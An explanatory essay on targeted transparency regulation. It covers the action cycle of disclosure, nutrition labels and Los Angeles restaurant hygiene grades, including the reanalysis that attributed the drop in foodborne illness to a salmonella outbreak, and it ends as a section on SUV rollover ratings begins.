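# When targeted transparency policies change the behavior of those who must disclose

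## The action cycle and its conditions

Targeted transparency is a form of regulation in which a government requires companies or public agencies to publish standardized, comparable facts in order to reduce a specific risk or improve a specific service. Examples include the nutrition panels on American packaged foods, school report cards, and the fuel-economy stickers on new cars. Under the nutrition-panel law, bakers still decide how much fat to put in a cookie, and shoppers still decide whether to buy it. The law is meant to change bakers' recipes by informing shoppers' choices.

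The idea is old. In 1906, after journalists had described filthy conditions in large meatpacking plants, the US Congress required accurate labeling of food ingredients. Such laws remained rare for decades, and officials gathered facts about risks mainly for other officials. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, date the change to the mid-1980s, when optimism about information technology made disclosure a favorite tool of American legislators. Their working paper was part of a Harvard research project on whether these policies work. In *Full Disclosure*, the book that grew out of the project, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) recall that they began as skeptics and became pragmatists after finding that some policies were costly failures and others clearly worked.

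They explain the difference by arguing that publication alone does very little. A policy must influence two groups. Users are anyone who might act on the published facts, including customers, workers, investors, campaign groups and regulators. Disclosers are the companies or agencies that must publish and whose behavior the policy aims to change. Users have to consider the facts in their ordinary decisions, and disclosers then have to consider users' reactions in theirs. Policies quite often fail at one of these two steps.

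### What sets it apart from other rules

People often use "transparency" for any law that opens something up, so targeted transparency needs to be distinguished from other policies. Freedom-of-information laws, such as the American act of 1966, give citizens access to whatever documents a government holds. They aim at openness itself rather than at any particular risk. Warnings do address a particular risk, but they leave out the facts. The label "keep out of the reach of children" gives only the instruction that experts settled on after weighing the evidence. Targeted transparency, such as a nutrition panel, gives shoppers the figures and lets them judge for themselves.

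Fixed standards and taxes also send employers a clearer signal than targeted transparency does. American governments have used all three to make workplaces safer. Massachusetts passed a factory law in 1886, and inspectors under laws of this type enforced specific requirements such as shields on machinery. Compulsory insurance for injured workers began in Maryland in 1902. Under such schemes, employers with bad injury records pay higher premiums, which work as a tax on injuries. Federal regulators added targeted transparency only in 1983, when they required employers to tell workers about hazardous chemicals. Under standards and taxes, the government tells employers clearly what they must do or pay. Under transparency, the signal comes from the users of the information and is faint and hard to read, and employers may lawfully do nothing about the hazard itself.

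Disclosers may not stay silent or lie. Fung and colleagues insist in the book that disclosure policies do not work without enforcement, though some advocates hope these policies will save on inspectors. Somebody must check that the figures are reported and true.

### Six steps from a law to a better product

The 2004 working paper breaks the process into six steps, which Fung and colleagues call the action cycle. Cookies will serve as the example.

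First, a legislature orders food companies to label their products. Second, the companies print new information on the packet, in this case grams of fat and sugar. Third, the user, here a shopper, reads the label, interprets it, and weighs it against price and taste. Fourth, the shopper buys a different cookie or none. Fifth, the discloser's managers must notice that sales have changed and work out why. Sixth, they respond, perhaps with a new recipe.

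The chain has more steps than the one behind a standard or a tax, and each step depends on the one before it. The process stops at step three if a shopper never looks at the panel, and at step five if a company sees its sales fall but blames the weather. It can also fail in two less obvious ways, discussed below, in which everybody acts but in the wrong direction.

### When facts enter a user's decisions

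Shoppers may ignore information about food even when it is free and accurate. One explanation starts from the work of the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people with limited time and attention settle for a choice that is good enough. They rely on brands, habits and the advice of friends, and new facts have to overcome these shortcuts to affect their decisions. Facts become "embedded" in decisions when people use them routinely, and three things determine whether this happens.

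The first is perceived value, which means the information must help users toward something they already want. People will not read more about a product if they think they know enough about it or have no real choice. A hygiene grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant, and workers who can neither change jobs nor influence their managers gain little from a list of chemicals. These two means of pressure go by the borrowed terms exit (going elsewhere) and voice (demanding change), and users who have neither have little reason to pay attention.

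The second condition is that the information must fit how and when people decide. A hurried shopper needs a format that takes seconds to read, at the shelf. Someone buying a house needs to know about the local school before signing the contract, but school report cards are not usually available in real estate offices. Where one person decides on behalf of another, the information must suit the agent's habits. Fung and colleagues suggest sending school results home to parents with the re-enrollment form, a small change that might greatly increase their use.

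The third condition is that people can understand the information. The working paper reports that most American shoppers do not understand what "protein," "carbohydrate" or "calorie" means, so a label can be valuable and well placed and still fail. Officials can simplify complicated data into a grade or a row of stars, but the rating loses detail and reflects the experts' view of what matters instead of the user's. People also need to be able to picture what the rating describes. The color-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 were as simple as a restaurant grade, but a move from yellow to orange did not tell anyone what the danger was, where it was or what to do about it. Campaign groups, journalists and other intermediaries can sometimes explain the information, but they have their own aims and may exaggerate.

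The effort of finding information affects all three. People will search for facts about a car or a retirement fund because the choice has large consequences, but they will not do so for a packet of cookies.

### When reactions enter a discloser's decisions

The same three tests apply to disclosers. Users' responses, rather than the disclosed facts, must become embedded in disclosers' decisions, because disclosers already knew the facts or could have known them.

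Value means that the response affects something the organization cares about: profit, market share and reputation for a company, public support and trust for an agency. A school may improve when its enrollment falls, but is unlikely to do so when its former pupils cannot find good jobs years later, since that does not hurt the school. Compatibility means that managers can receive the signal and have the means to act on it. Political candidates cannot tell which votes they lost over their donors, and a small food company may lack the money to develop a healthier line. Comprehensibility means that managers correctly identify the cause of the response. A cereal maker whose sugary brand is losing sales may blame a rival's advertising when the cause is that shoppers are reading the label.

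A small calculation shows how these conditions multiply. The figures are invented. Suppose a firm has 1,000 customers and must publish an unflattering fact about its product. Of these customers 60% notice the fact, half of those who notice understand it, and a fifth of those who understand take their business elsewhere:

1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 60 customers lost.

If each customer is worth a margin of $50, the firm loses $3,000. It would therefore make a $2,000 improvement that kept them all. If only 30% notice and everything else stays the same, thirty customers leave and the loss is $1,500. The firm then does nothing, because the improvement would cost more than that. The firm breaks even on the improvement when 40% notice. So a policy can inform many people, and even change what some of them do, without changing the discloser's behavior.

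Halving any other link, including those inside the firm, has the same result as halving the share who notice. If 60 customers leave and managers attribute half of the departures to price, they blame the published figure for only $1,500 of the loss and don't pay to improve the product. If the firm can make the figure look better for $500 without changing the product, even the full $3,000 loss may not lead to an improvement.

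Many firms act before customers leave, earlier than the calculation assumes. American food companies began to introduce healthier product lines well before nutrition labels became compulsory, and some chemical manufacturers promised deep cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures. In an anticipatory response like these, the discloser changes because it expects users to react. Fung and colleagues compare it to deterrence under ordinary regulation, where firms obey a rule before an inspector visits. Managers are responding to a forecast of the users' part in the six steps, which users have not yet carried out.

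The theory is harder to test because disclosers can anticipate how users will react. If customers don't react, a researcher may conclude that the policy failed, when disclosers had already changed their behavior and left customers nothing to react to. A researcher may also attribute a change to users when they didn't cause it. Some companies had never added up their toxic emissions until the law required it, and some chief executives said that having to sign the report made them attend to the total for the first time. A firm that changes for this reason is responding to what it learned about itself, not to users' actual or expected reactions.

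### Effect, effectiveness and the record of nutrition labels

In this framework, a policy has an effect if it changes behavior, but it is effective only if the change significantly advances the policy's aim. Nutrition labels on cookies illustrate the difference. Congress passed the nutrition labeling law in 1990 to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illnesses. If shoppers keep choosing cookies by price and taste, the label has no effect. If they use it to choose cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, it has an effect but is not effective, because lowering the risk of these diseases depends heavily on eating less saturated fat. If enough shoppers choose cookies low in saturated fat, the label may become effective. The 2007 book adds a fourth possibility, in which people switch to the healthier cookie but eat so many more of them that the benefit disappears.

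Mandatory nutrition labels have a mixed record. Surveys collected by Fung and colleagues suggest that more people read labels once labeling became compulsory, though 70% of adults wanted labels that were easier to understand. Sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell. One study associated label reading with a gain of 3.5 to 6.1 points on the Healthy Eating Index, a 100-point measure of diet quality. But label readers tended to be more educated and more interested in health, while older and poorer shoppers changed little. The law also did not cover restaurants, fast food or delicatessens, which accounted for about half of Americans' food spending.

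Companies responded strategically. Christine Moorman found in a 1998 study that manufacturers added desirable ingredients to their main brands without removing the undesirable ones, and sold reduced-fat and reduced-salt versions as separate spin-off products. Shoppers who wanted healthier food had more choice, but the cookies other shoppers bought still had their fat and sugar.

It is harder to tell whether anyone became healthier. The share of calories that Americans took from fat fell from 41.1% in 1977–78 to 33.6% in 1995, but the labels became compulsory only in 1994, so nearly all of that period came before the policy. Total calories did not fall, and fat consumption per person rose markedly between 1997 and 2000.

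Researchers deal with this problem through a difference-in-differences comparison, which measures a group the policy reaches and a group it does not, both before and after the policy. They use the change in the second group to estimate what would have happened anyway, and subtract it from the change in the first. If label readers gain one pound on average while non-readers gain three, the estimated effect of the labels is a reduction of two pounds, even though both groups gained weight. In 2006, Variyam and Cawley compared people who said they used labels with people who did not, before and after the labeling law. They found lower body weight and less obesity among non-Hispanic white women, a benefit they valued at $63 billion to $166 billion over 20 years. The method assumes that both groups would have changed in parallel without the policy. There is reason to doubt that here, because people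 decide for themselves whether to read labels, and those who started may already have been watching their weight. The comparison is more convincing when a law or a border, rather than the individual, determines who is in each group.

### How embedded information can still fail

Even when the disclosed facts have become part of everybody's routine, a policy can miss its aim. One reason is that users want something different from what legislators wanted. Congress was worried about heart disease and cancer when it required nutrition labels, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight. According to the cited research, dieters focused on fat and overlooked calories, bought low-fat products that were high in calories, and gave up on labels when they did not get thinner. Food companies then had to guess which of several goals their customers had. Legislators in American states passed laws that publish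 the addresses of released sex offenders to help residents take care. Some residents used the addresses to harass the offenders and, in a few extreme cases, to kill them.

Either side may also misread what it sees. Journalists treated the pounds of chemicals a factory released as a measure of danger, although a pound of one chemical can be far more harmful than a pound of another. Their lists of the "worst" polluters encouraged managers to reduce total pounds, which does not necessarily reduce risk.

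Disclosers can also game the policy by improving the published figure without improving what it is meant to measure. Teachers can drill pupils for the test used in the report card, and a factory can lower its reported emissions by changing how it estimates them. Fung and colleagues point out that disclosers have a standing motive to do this, because companies advertise good news without any law, so a mandate mostly forces them to reveal bad news. Mandates also generally have loopholes because each is a political compromise.

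A company has to act in line with the legislators' goals, but it doesn't have to share them. A baker who cuts saturated fat only to win customers does as much for public health as one who does it to prevent heart disease. Problems arise when the cheapest way to please users, or to seem to please them, leads the company away from the policy's aim.

### How eight American policies fared

Of the eight American policies rated under this scheme, three were rated highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. A highly effective policy had significantly changed the behavior of most users and disclosers in the intended direction. A moderately effective policy had changed the behavior of a substantial part of them but left gaps or had unintended consequences. An ineffective policy had changed little or had pushed behavior the wrong way. The ratings of embeddedness below come from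 the 2007 book.

| Policy | Embedded in users' decisions | Embedded in disclosers' decisions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate financial reports | High | High | Highly effective |
| Restaurant hygiene grades, Los Angeles | High | High | Highly effective |
| Mortgage lending data | Moderate to high | Low day to day, high around mergers | Highly effective |
| Nutrition labels | High for some, low for others | Moderate | Moderately effective |
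| Toxic-release reports | Low | Low to moderate | Moderately effective |
| Workplace chemical hazard sheets | Low for workers, moderate for firms choosing suppliers | Low toward workers, moderate toward customers | Moderately effective |
| Heart-surgery report cards, New York and Pennsylvania | Low | Low to moderate | Ineffective |
| Notices of plant closings and mass layoffs | Low | Low | Ineffective |

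The working paper and the book group the policies the same way, but some of the underlying ratings changed. The 2004 working paper rated nutrition labels as strongly embedded in food companies' decisions. The 2007 book lowered that rating to "moderate" but kept the same overall verdict. The book also acknowledges that New York's surgery reports "may be moderately effective," so the "ineffective" rating rests on Pennsylvania's reports.

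The ranking in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) rests on the researchers' own reading of cases and on earlier studies by other people. They judged from case analyses how deeply each of the eight policies was embedded, then checked whether the effectiveness they would predict from this agreed with the earlier studies. Some of those studies covered only one link of the chain, such as whether workers understood a data sheet. The researchers also say they developed their theory inductively from cases, so its agreement with these eight policies is weaker evidence than agreement with eight new ones would be.

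Two rows look doubtful. Toxic-release reports score low with users and little better with disclosers, yet they are ranked in the same group as nutrition labels. The book attributes this to companies' fear of bad publicity and new regulation. That is plausible, but it means a policy can do fairly well without the double embedding that the theory treats as the main condition of success. Surgery report cards, by contrast, may be ranked too low. The book's inventory of research on them lists four studies as "effective," two as "moderately effective" and none as "ineffective." Seven others, listed under "no effect," mostly examined whether patients and doctors paid attention to the reports. The ranking seems to give more weight to the missing response from patients and doctors than to the improvement at the end of the chain. It is best read as an informed summary of what was known by about 2006,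 with the top and bottom rows more reliable than the rest.

### Where disclosure is the right tool

The working paper draws three classes of problem from the eight cases. In the first, transparency alone can solve the problem. People choose poorly because they lack certain facts, they would be willing and able to choose differently if they had those facts, and their new choices would push disclosers in the direction the policy intends. Restaurant hygiene is in this class. Fung and colleagues thought in 2004 that hospital safety might be too, despite disappointing results up to then, because patients, employers and insurers all want safe hospitals and hospitals have reasons to please them.

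In the second class, the facts are useful but the people who have them lack the power to get a response, so disclosure needs other regulation alongside it. The paper's example is mortgage lending. Community groups could show from published data that banks discriminated, but may have lacked the power to make them stop until rules against discrimination gave the banks a reason to listen. The paper also lists mortgage lending in the first class, a page earlier, but its evidence fits the second class better. This means that one of the three great successes doesn't support the case for disclosure on its own.

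The third class consists of problems for which disclosure is the wrong tool, however well designed. Users may have no choices, their goals may conflict with the policy's, or they may have no way to influence the discloser. Plant closings are the main example. A company needs to keep its plans secret until late and a town needs to know early, so hardly any disclosure date suits both. The class also includes product markets where buyers care about price or styling and very little about safety. Labels in those markets are likely to waste money without some effort to educate buyers.

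In *Targeting Transparency*, published in *Science*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) added conditions that concern the information and the government more than the users. They advise policymakers to look for another approach when there is no consensus on how to measure the thing in question, when nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to design and oversee the system. The lack of an agreed metric is perhaps the most basic problem, because without one disclosures cannot be standardized and users cannot compare them. Weil and colleagues also prefer standards or financial incentives where the government already knows the outcome it wants, such as the adoption of a particular safety practice. For some hazards, such as mercury in food, they would ban the substance, because a label would lead only some people to avoid it.

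## Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Restaurants in most of Los Angeles County must display a letter grade for hygiene in the front window. The grades date from January 1998, and Weil and colleagues counted them among their three highly effective policies. They are central to research on disclosure, largely because two economists reported in 2003 that they had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by a fifth. Later work undermined that result, but the same economists' findings about customers and kitchens have held up better.

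Los Angeles County's restaurant grading policy began with a television report, "Behind the Kitchen Door," in which the local CBS station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens on three consecutive evenings in November 1997. County inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but diners seldom saw the results. On December 16 the Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to require restaurants to post the results in their windows, despite objections from the California Restaurant Association. The rule took effect a month later.

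An inspector starts from 100 points and deducts a set number for each violation: five for food at the wrong temperature, three for evidence of cockroaches, two for a toilet that works but is dirty. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. If the score is below 70, the card shows the number instead of a letter. The county closes a restaurant that scores under 60 twice in a row or has a severe problem such as an infestation.

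### Why the grades suited diners

Diners value this information because they want to avoid food poisoning and can usually eat somewhere else if a C puts them off. The county had about 20,000 restaurants when grading began. The supervisors wanted the same thing as the diners, while Congress and the dieters who read nutrition labels had different goals. The card is posted where people see it before they sit down or order, and they can read it in a second. Anyone who has been to an American school understands an A, a B and a C.

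Owners can also interpret their customers' reaction. They know when the grade card changed, can compare revenue before and after, and can use the inspector's list of violations to see what to fix.

The cards cost little, but they depend on costly inspections. *Disclosing Restaurant Hygiene to Protect Public Health*, a Transparency Policy Project case study drawn from Fung and colleagues' book, puts the number of inspections at about 75,000 in 2003.

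### Higher scores and higher takings

The main evidence comes from *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003), which combines records of every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, quarterly revenue from confidential sales-tax files, and hospital admissions throughout California from 1995 to 1999. Matching inspections to tax files and dropping restaurants with gaps in their payments left 13,544 restaurants, or 57% of the county's total.

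The circumstances were good for research. The ordinance came quickly and without warning. Inspectors visited at random times, so of two similar restaurants, one might get its grade card in February and the other in June. Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether and when to require restaurants to display the cards.

Average scores rose from about 75 in 1996 to 90 in late 1998, mostly because the county changed how it scored inspections. In July 1997 it stopped deducting points for the inspector's overall impression, which by Jin and Leslie's estimate added 8.1 points. A smaller revision in March 1998 added 2.3. They attribute 4.4 points, an improvement of 5.3%, to compulsory grade cards. That estimate rests mainly on comparing scores before and after the cards were introduced, because every restaurant inspected after January 16, 1998 received one, leaving no control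 group.

For revenue, they had a better comparison group in the restaurants still waiting for their first graded inspection. Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, with revenue of about $260,000 a year, the difference between an A and a B was roughly $13,000. Only part of that is profit, but it could pay for a good deal of cleaning.

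### Cleaner kitchens or kinder inspectors

A higher score does not prove that a kitchen is cleaner. After January 1998 inspectors knew that a B would cost a restaurant money, and Jin and Leslie found signs that knowing this affected their scoring. Scores had followed a smooth curve before grade cards, but afterward they clustered at 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Some owners may have aimed only for 90, but Jin and Leslie thought it more likely that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short.

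One way to distinguish real improvements from lenient inspection was to look at faults in the building, such as poor ventilation, too few washrooms or damaged walls. An inspector who ignores these takes a risk, because the next inspector will see them too. These faults fell by the equivalent of 19%.

The other test used hospital admissions, since people would have fallen ill as often as before if only the inspectors had changed their behavior. In Los Angeles County, admissions for foodborne illness fell 20%, from an average of 412 a year in 1995–97 to 330 in 1998–99. In the rest of California they fell 2%. Jin and Leslie also found that admissions for other digestive disorders, which restaurant grades should not affect, were higher after 1998 than before. Using a statistical model, they estimated that compulsory grades reduced foodborne illness by about 20%.

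Some of this decline could have come from diners switching from dirty restaurants to clean ones, without any kitchen becoming cleaner. Jin and Leslie used the revenue records to estimate how much diners had switched, and concluded that this could not explain the whole decline, so restaurants must have improved as well. Their reasoning is careful, but this conclusion depends entirely on the hospital figures.

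### Where display was optional

In cities that had not yet adopted the ordinance requiring restaurants to post their grade cards, inspectors still issued official cards, and restaurants chose whether to post them. Scores rose there too, by 3.25 points, compared with 4.4 points where posting was compulsory.

The economic theory of unraveling would explain this. If restaurants can prove their quality at no cost, those with an A will post it. Diners then take an empty window as a sign of a B or worse, so restaurants with a B post theirs to avoid being mistaken for a C, and so on down the scale, until nearly everyone discloses without a law. Jin and Leslie did not treat their results as strong evidence of unraveling, because most cities made display compulsory within the year. Restaurants elsewhere could expect the same rule and may have cleaned up in anticipation.

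The revenue figures fit the theory poorly. Where display was optional, revenue rose 3.3% at restaurants with an A, and Jin and Leslie could not distinguish the changes at restaurants with a B or a C from that gain. They suspect that diners had heard from the press that display was compulsory and assumed that a restaurant with no grade in its window had not been inspected yet. If so, a restaurant could hide a B without losing business.

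Jin and Leslie ask why restaurants did not advertise their inspection scores before 1998, when they could have. One explanation they offer is that disclosure helps a restaurant only when there is a standard card. A homemade poster showing a score of 84 means little to a diner who has never seen another restaurant's score.

Food businesses in England and Wales receive hygiene ratings on the same scale from 0 to 5. Welsh law has required businesses in Wales to display their ratings since 2013, while businesses in England can choose whether to. This comparison is more settled than the one in Los Angeles because English restaurants have not been a few months away from a compulsory rule, as restaurants in Los Angeles were.

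### The salmonella outbreak

The hospital result had already influenced policy by the time other researchers checked it. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, count nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide that adopted restaurant grades after 2003. In 61% of the debates they identified, officials or commentators cited the fall in illness. Ho and colleagues had also believed the result. While planning a randomized trial of grades in Seattle and the surrounding county, with foodborne hospital admissions as the main outcome, they found that admissions varied too much for the trial to detect even a 20% effect, and they wanted to know why Los Angeles had been different.

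They extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added the illnesses that California doctors and laboratories must report by law. These reports include cases missing from the hospital records, since only 27% of laboratory-confirmed salmonella cases lead to a hospital stay.

In these longer records, they found one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. It hit Southern California, peaked around 1994, and faded over the rest of the decade. The main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch, and egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures. Northern California did not have the outbreak. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, so they saw the decline in Los Angeles but not the earlier rise, and they compared Los Angeles with the rest of the state, which had largely avoided the outbreak.

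Neighboring Orange County has not graded restaurants in modern times. It had much the same outbreak and an even sharper fall in 1998.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

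Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied Jin and Leslie's model to the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The test should have shown no effect, because none of the counties changed its rules that year. San Diego and Riverside had graded restaurants for decades, and the others did not grade them at the time. The model still produced an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

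### The missing term

Jin and Leslie's model also omitted what Ho and colleagues call an interaction term, which would have let foodborne illness in the comparison area change at its own rate after 1998. Jin and Leslie were comparing foodborne illness with other digestive illness, in Los Angeles and in the comparison area, before and after 1998. This is a difference-in-differences comparison with one more difference added, and it needs a separate trend for each illness in each place. Without the term, their equation allowed the two illnesses to follow different trends in Los Angeles but gave them a single shared trend in the comparison area.

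The error is easiest to see when the rest of Southern California serves as the comparison. On the logarithmic scale that both teams used, foodborne admissions fell by 0.19 in Los Angeles and by 0.19 in the other counties. Other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and by 0.09 in the other counties. With all four trends in place, the effect of grades is close to zero:

(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01.

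With a shared trend, the model gives the other counties the average of their fall and their rise, −0.05, for both illnesses. Los Angeles then appears to have done much better than its neighbors on foodborne illness and much worse on everything else. The model counts both gaps as the effect of grades. Its fitted changes for Los Angeles also differ slightly, at −0.20 and 0.09:

(−0.20 + 0.05) − (0.09 + 0.05) = −0.29.

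That corresponds to a fall of about a quarter in foodborne admissions, in a comparison where Los Angeles and its neighbors had in fact moved together. (Ho and colleagues' unrounded figures give 0.02 and −0.28.)

Adding the missing term shrinks the estimate for compulsory grades from −0.31 to −0.20, which is still statistically significant, if the comparison is still with the rest of California and the list of diseases stays the same. The estimate becomes indistinguishable from zero if the comparison is with Southern California, or if the count also includes campylobacter, a common foodborne bacterium that Jin and Leslie had left out.

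### What survives

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, maintain that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they report that the decline is pronounced only against central and northern California and is statistically insignificant against the rest of Southern California. They suggest this may be because the Los Angeles rule also had benefits in neighboring counties.

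Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, quote Jin and Leslie as accepting that results with the interaction term are "more trustworthy." Handan-Nader and Ho find the spillover explanation implausible. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. Inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and reached other counties later. But the model shows a drop of the same size across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998. Spillovers would also have undermined the original study, which used nearby areas as comparisons.

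The outbreak is the better explanation, but the grades may still have prevented some illness that does not show up in these data. Hospital admissions for food poisoning are few and come in clusters. Ho and colleagues calculate that a single outbreak traced to the poultry company Foster Farms in 2014 may have equaled nearly a fifth of California's usual annual total. In an earlier version of their paper, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2017) warn that sound research designs lack the power to detect even substantial effects.

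Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the earlier findings on inspection scores or revenue, and they offer no evidence against them. The tax records therefore still support the users' half of the action cycle, in which diners noticed the grades and spent accordingly. The evidence that disclosers improved is weaker. Scores rose, but some of the rise was leniency, and Jin and Leslie could not tell how much. The best remaining sign that owners did real work is the drop in building faults, which does not depend on the hospital records. The grades therefore had an effect in Fung and colleagues' sense, but whether they were effective is unknown, because the supervisors wanted fewer people to fall ill and nobody has shown that this happened.

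### How the grades lost information

When the program began, 58% of Los Angeles restaurants received an A, according to the Transparency Policy Project. By 2003, 83% did. The increase might mean that most kitchens had become clean, but grades also become less useful to diners as more restaurants receive the same one.

Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten American jurisdictions and found that nearly all restaurants in San Diego had an A. Scores varied a lot in New York City, which introduced letter grades in July 2010, but much of the variation was noise, and a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean inspectors would find the restaurant next time. Diners in either city could therefore learn little from an A.

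Ho also found that New York's system drew inspectors away from more serious hazards because they spent time on return visits to settle grade disputes. He could detect no reduction in foodborne illness after 2010, though the limits of illness data also apply to that finding.

Restaurant scores in Los Angeles have clustered at 90 for decades. Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, measured the leniency behind this clustering using eleven types of violation for which inspectors may deduct either two or four points, depending on how serious they judge the violation to be. In inspections from 2014 to 2016, restaurants on the edge of a better grade were 28–40% more likely to receive the smaller deduction, even compared with restaurants that were cleaner overall. Among inspections where this choice could decide the letter grade, manipulation probably improved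 the grade in 27%.

The county tried to stop this in 2017 by adding a three-point penalty for restaurants with more than one four-point violation. As a result, a four-point deduction could lower some restaurants' letter grades when it would not have before. *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* (Makofske 2025) estimates that inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction in those cases. Inspectors varied widely, and those who were most lenient when a grade was at stake appeared to be stricter than their colleagues the rest of the time.

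Independent inspectors score restaurants in Los Angeles, which was supposed to prevent gaming. The letter grades made gaming worse, because one more point raises a restaurant from a B to an A at 89 but does not change its grade at 94. A card showing the full score would give inspectors less reason to round up, but diners would find it a little harder to read.

Restaurants that know roughly when an inspector will come can also clean for the visit and then let standards slip. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho points out that restaurants in San Diego and Los Angeles could pay for a new inspection the next day, and that owners in New York could roughly predict the inspector's return from the city's schedule. He recommends less predictable inspections and, where nearly every restaurant has an A, a higher threshold for earning one.

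### Later evidence from New York and San Francisco

In New York, inspectors add up points for violations, and a restaurant with 13 points or fewer earns an A. A restaurant that misses an A on the first visit gets a second inspection within about a month. If it misses again, it can contest the result before a tribunal and post a "Grade Pending" sign in the meantime.

Meltzer, Rothbart and colleagues (2015), in *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?*, used city records to follow restaurants before and after grading. Scores on the final inspection improved by about four points, or 17%, and continued to improve slowly, while first-visit scores initially got slightly worse. This pattern would be expected if owners waited for the warning before cleaning up. However, Meltzer and colleagues also cite research by Wong and others that found many more restaurants scoring in the A range on unannounced first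 visits.

Meltzer and colleagues found no clear effect on restaurants' total revenue. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Los Angeles findings, because the two studies measured different things. If diners move from restaurants with a B to restaurants with an A, total spending stays the same while individual owners gain or lose. A companion study they describe did find higher sales at restaurants with better grades. Owners deciding whether to clean their kitchens care about that difference, not the citywide total.

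The best evidence that placement matters comes from San Francisco, where Dai and Luca (2018) worked with the city and the review site Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Their paper, *Digitizing Disclosure*, reports that purchase intentions fell by 12% at restaurants with low scores relative to those with higher scores. Purchase intentions are actions such as looking up directions or calling the restaurant, according to The Columbian's *Yelp launches new hygiene alerts to flag restaurants in Chicago and LA*, so they indicate customer interest but don't measure sales.

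Dai and Luca then added a prominent alert that appeared only on the pages of restaurants with poor scores. Purchase intentions fell by a further 9%, although the alert added little information to the score. Restaurants that received one alert were also less likely to get another. Together these results look like a complete action cycle, but the second has the same weakness as the scores in Los Angeles, because it depends on an inspector who may know the consequences of a bad score.

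More recent evidence on illness is weak. Food Safety Magazine reports a survey in which American agencies that graded inspections had on average 61% fewer outbreaks and 25% fewer salmonella cases than agencies that did not. However, agencies choose whether to grade, and those that do may differ in funding, staffing or the restaurants they oversee. After the Los Angeles episode, a simple comparison between places is not persuasive evidence that grading reduces illness.

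### The general case against mandated disclosure

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known case against such policies in a 2011 article, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, and a 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*. They argue that disclosure requires too much of everyone. Lawmakers have to choose the right facts, companies have to present them well, and people have to read them, understand them and use them to make a better choice. Most people do not want to study an unfamiliar decision that closely. Individual disclosures are too long, and there are far too many for anyone to master them all. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure rules cost the government little, offend few people and offer a way to respond to the latest scandal.

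Restaurant grades seemed to be the exception. Ho notes that Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves described the grades in 2011 as a promising alternative to ordinary disclosure. By 2014 the pair had begun to doubt the "sensational" fall in illness, five years before Ho and colleagues published their reanalysis.

The grades answer part of the critique, because people read them and acted on them, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider say rarely happens. The sales-tax records are hard to explain otherwise. But somebody still has to decide what counts as an A, and that decision matters more when the grade is simpler. San Diego's grades, for example, were simple but could not help diners choose a restaurant.

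Kitchen hygiene is also easier to reduce to a letter than most subjects, because inspectors work from a checklist with fixed deductions and nearly all diners want the same thing. A mortgage, by contrast, has an interest rate, fees, a length and penalties for early repayment, and which of these matters most depends on the borrower. A single grade for mortgages would be quick to read, but it would hide the differences that borrowers most need to compare.

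## Rollover ratings for sport utility vehicles

Since January 2001, the US government has rated new cars and light trucks from one to five stars for resistance to rolling over. Like a restaurant grade, the rating takes a second to read, but it was meant to change the behavior of very different businesses. Los Angeles had about 20,000 restaurants, while a dozen or so carmakers build nearly all the vehicles Americans buy. Each carmaker employs engineers who can redesign a vehicle and analysts who study why it sells.

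The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, report that fewer than one in ten crashes serious enough to require a tow truck involve a rollover. But rollover crashes account for about 10,000 deaths a year, almost a third of all deaths among people riding in cars and light trucks. Sport utility vehicles (SUVs), which sit high off the ground, had the worst record. In 1999, rollovers were involved in 78% of SUV occupant deaths in single-vehicle crashes, compared with 46% for passenger cars.

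### The tire deaths and the law

In August 2000 the tire company Firestone recalled 6.5 million tires because they could lose their tread. Most were original equipment on the Ford Explorer, a popular SUV. In many crashes involving these tires, a tire came apart, the driver lost control and the Explorer rolled over. Just Auto, a trade news site, reports 271 US deaths linked to the tires and says Ford's own replacement program covered another 13.5 million tires.

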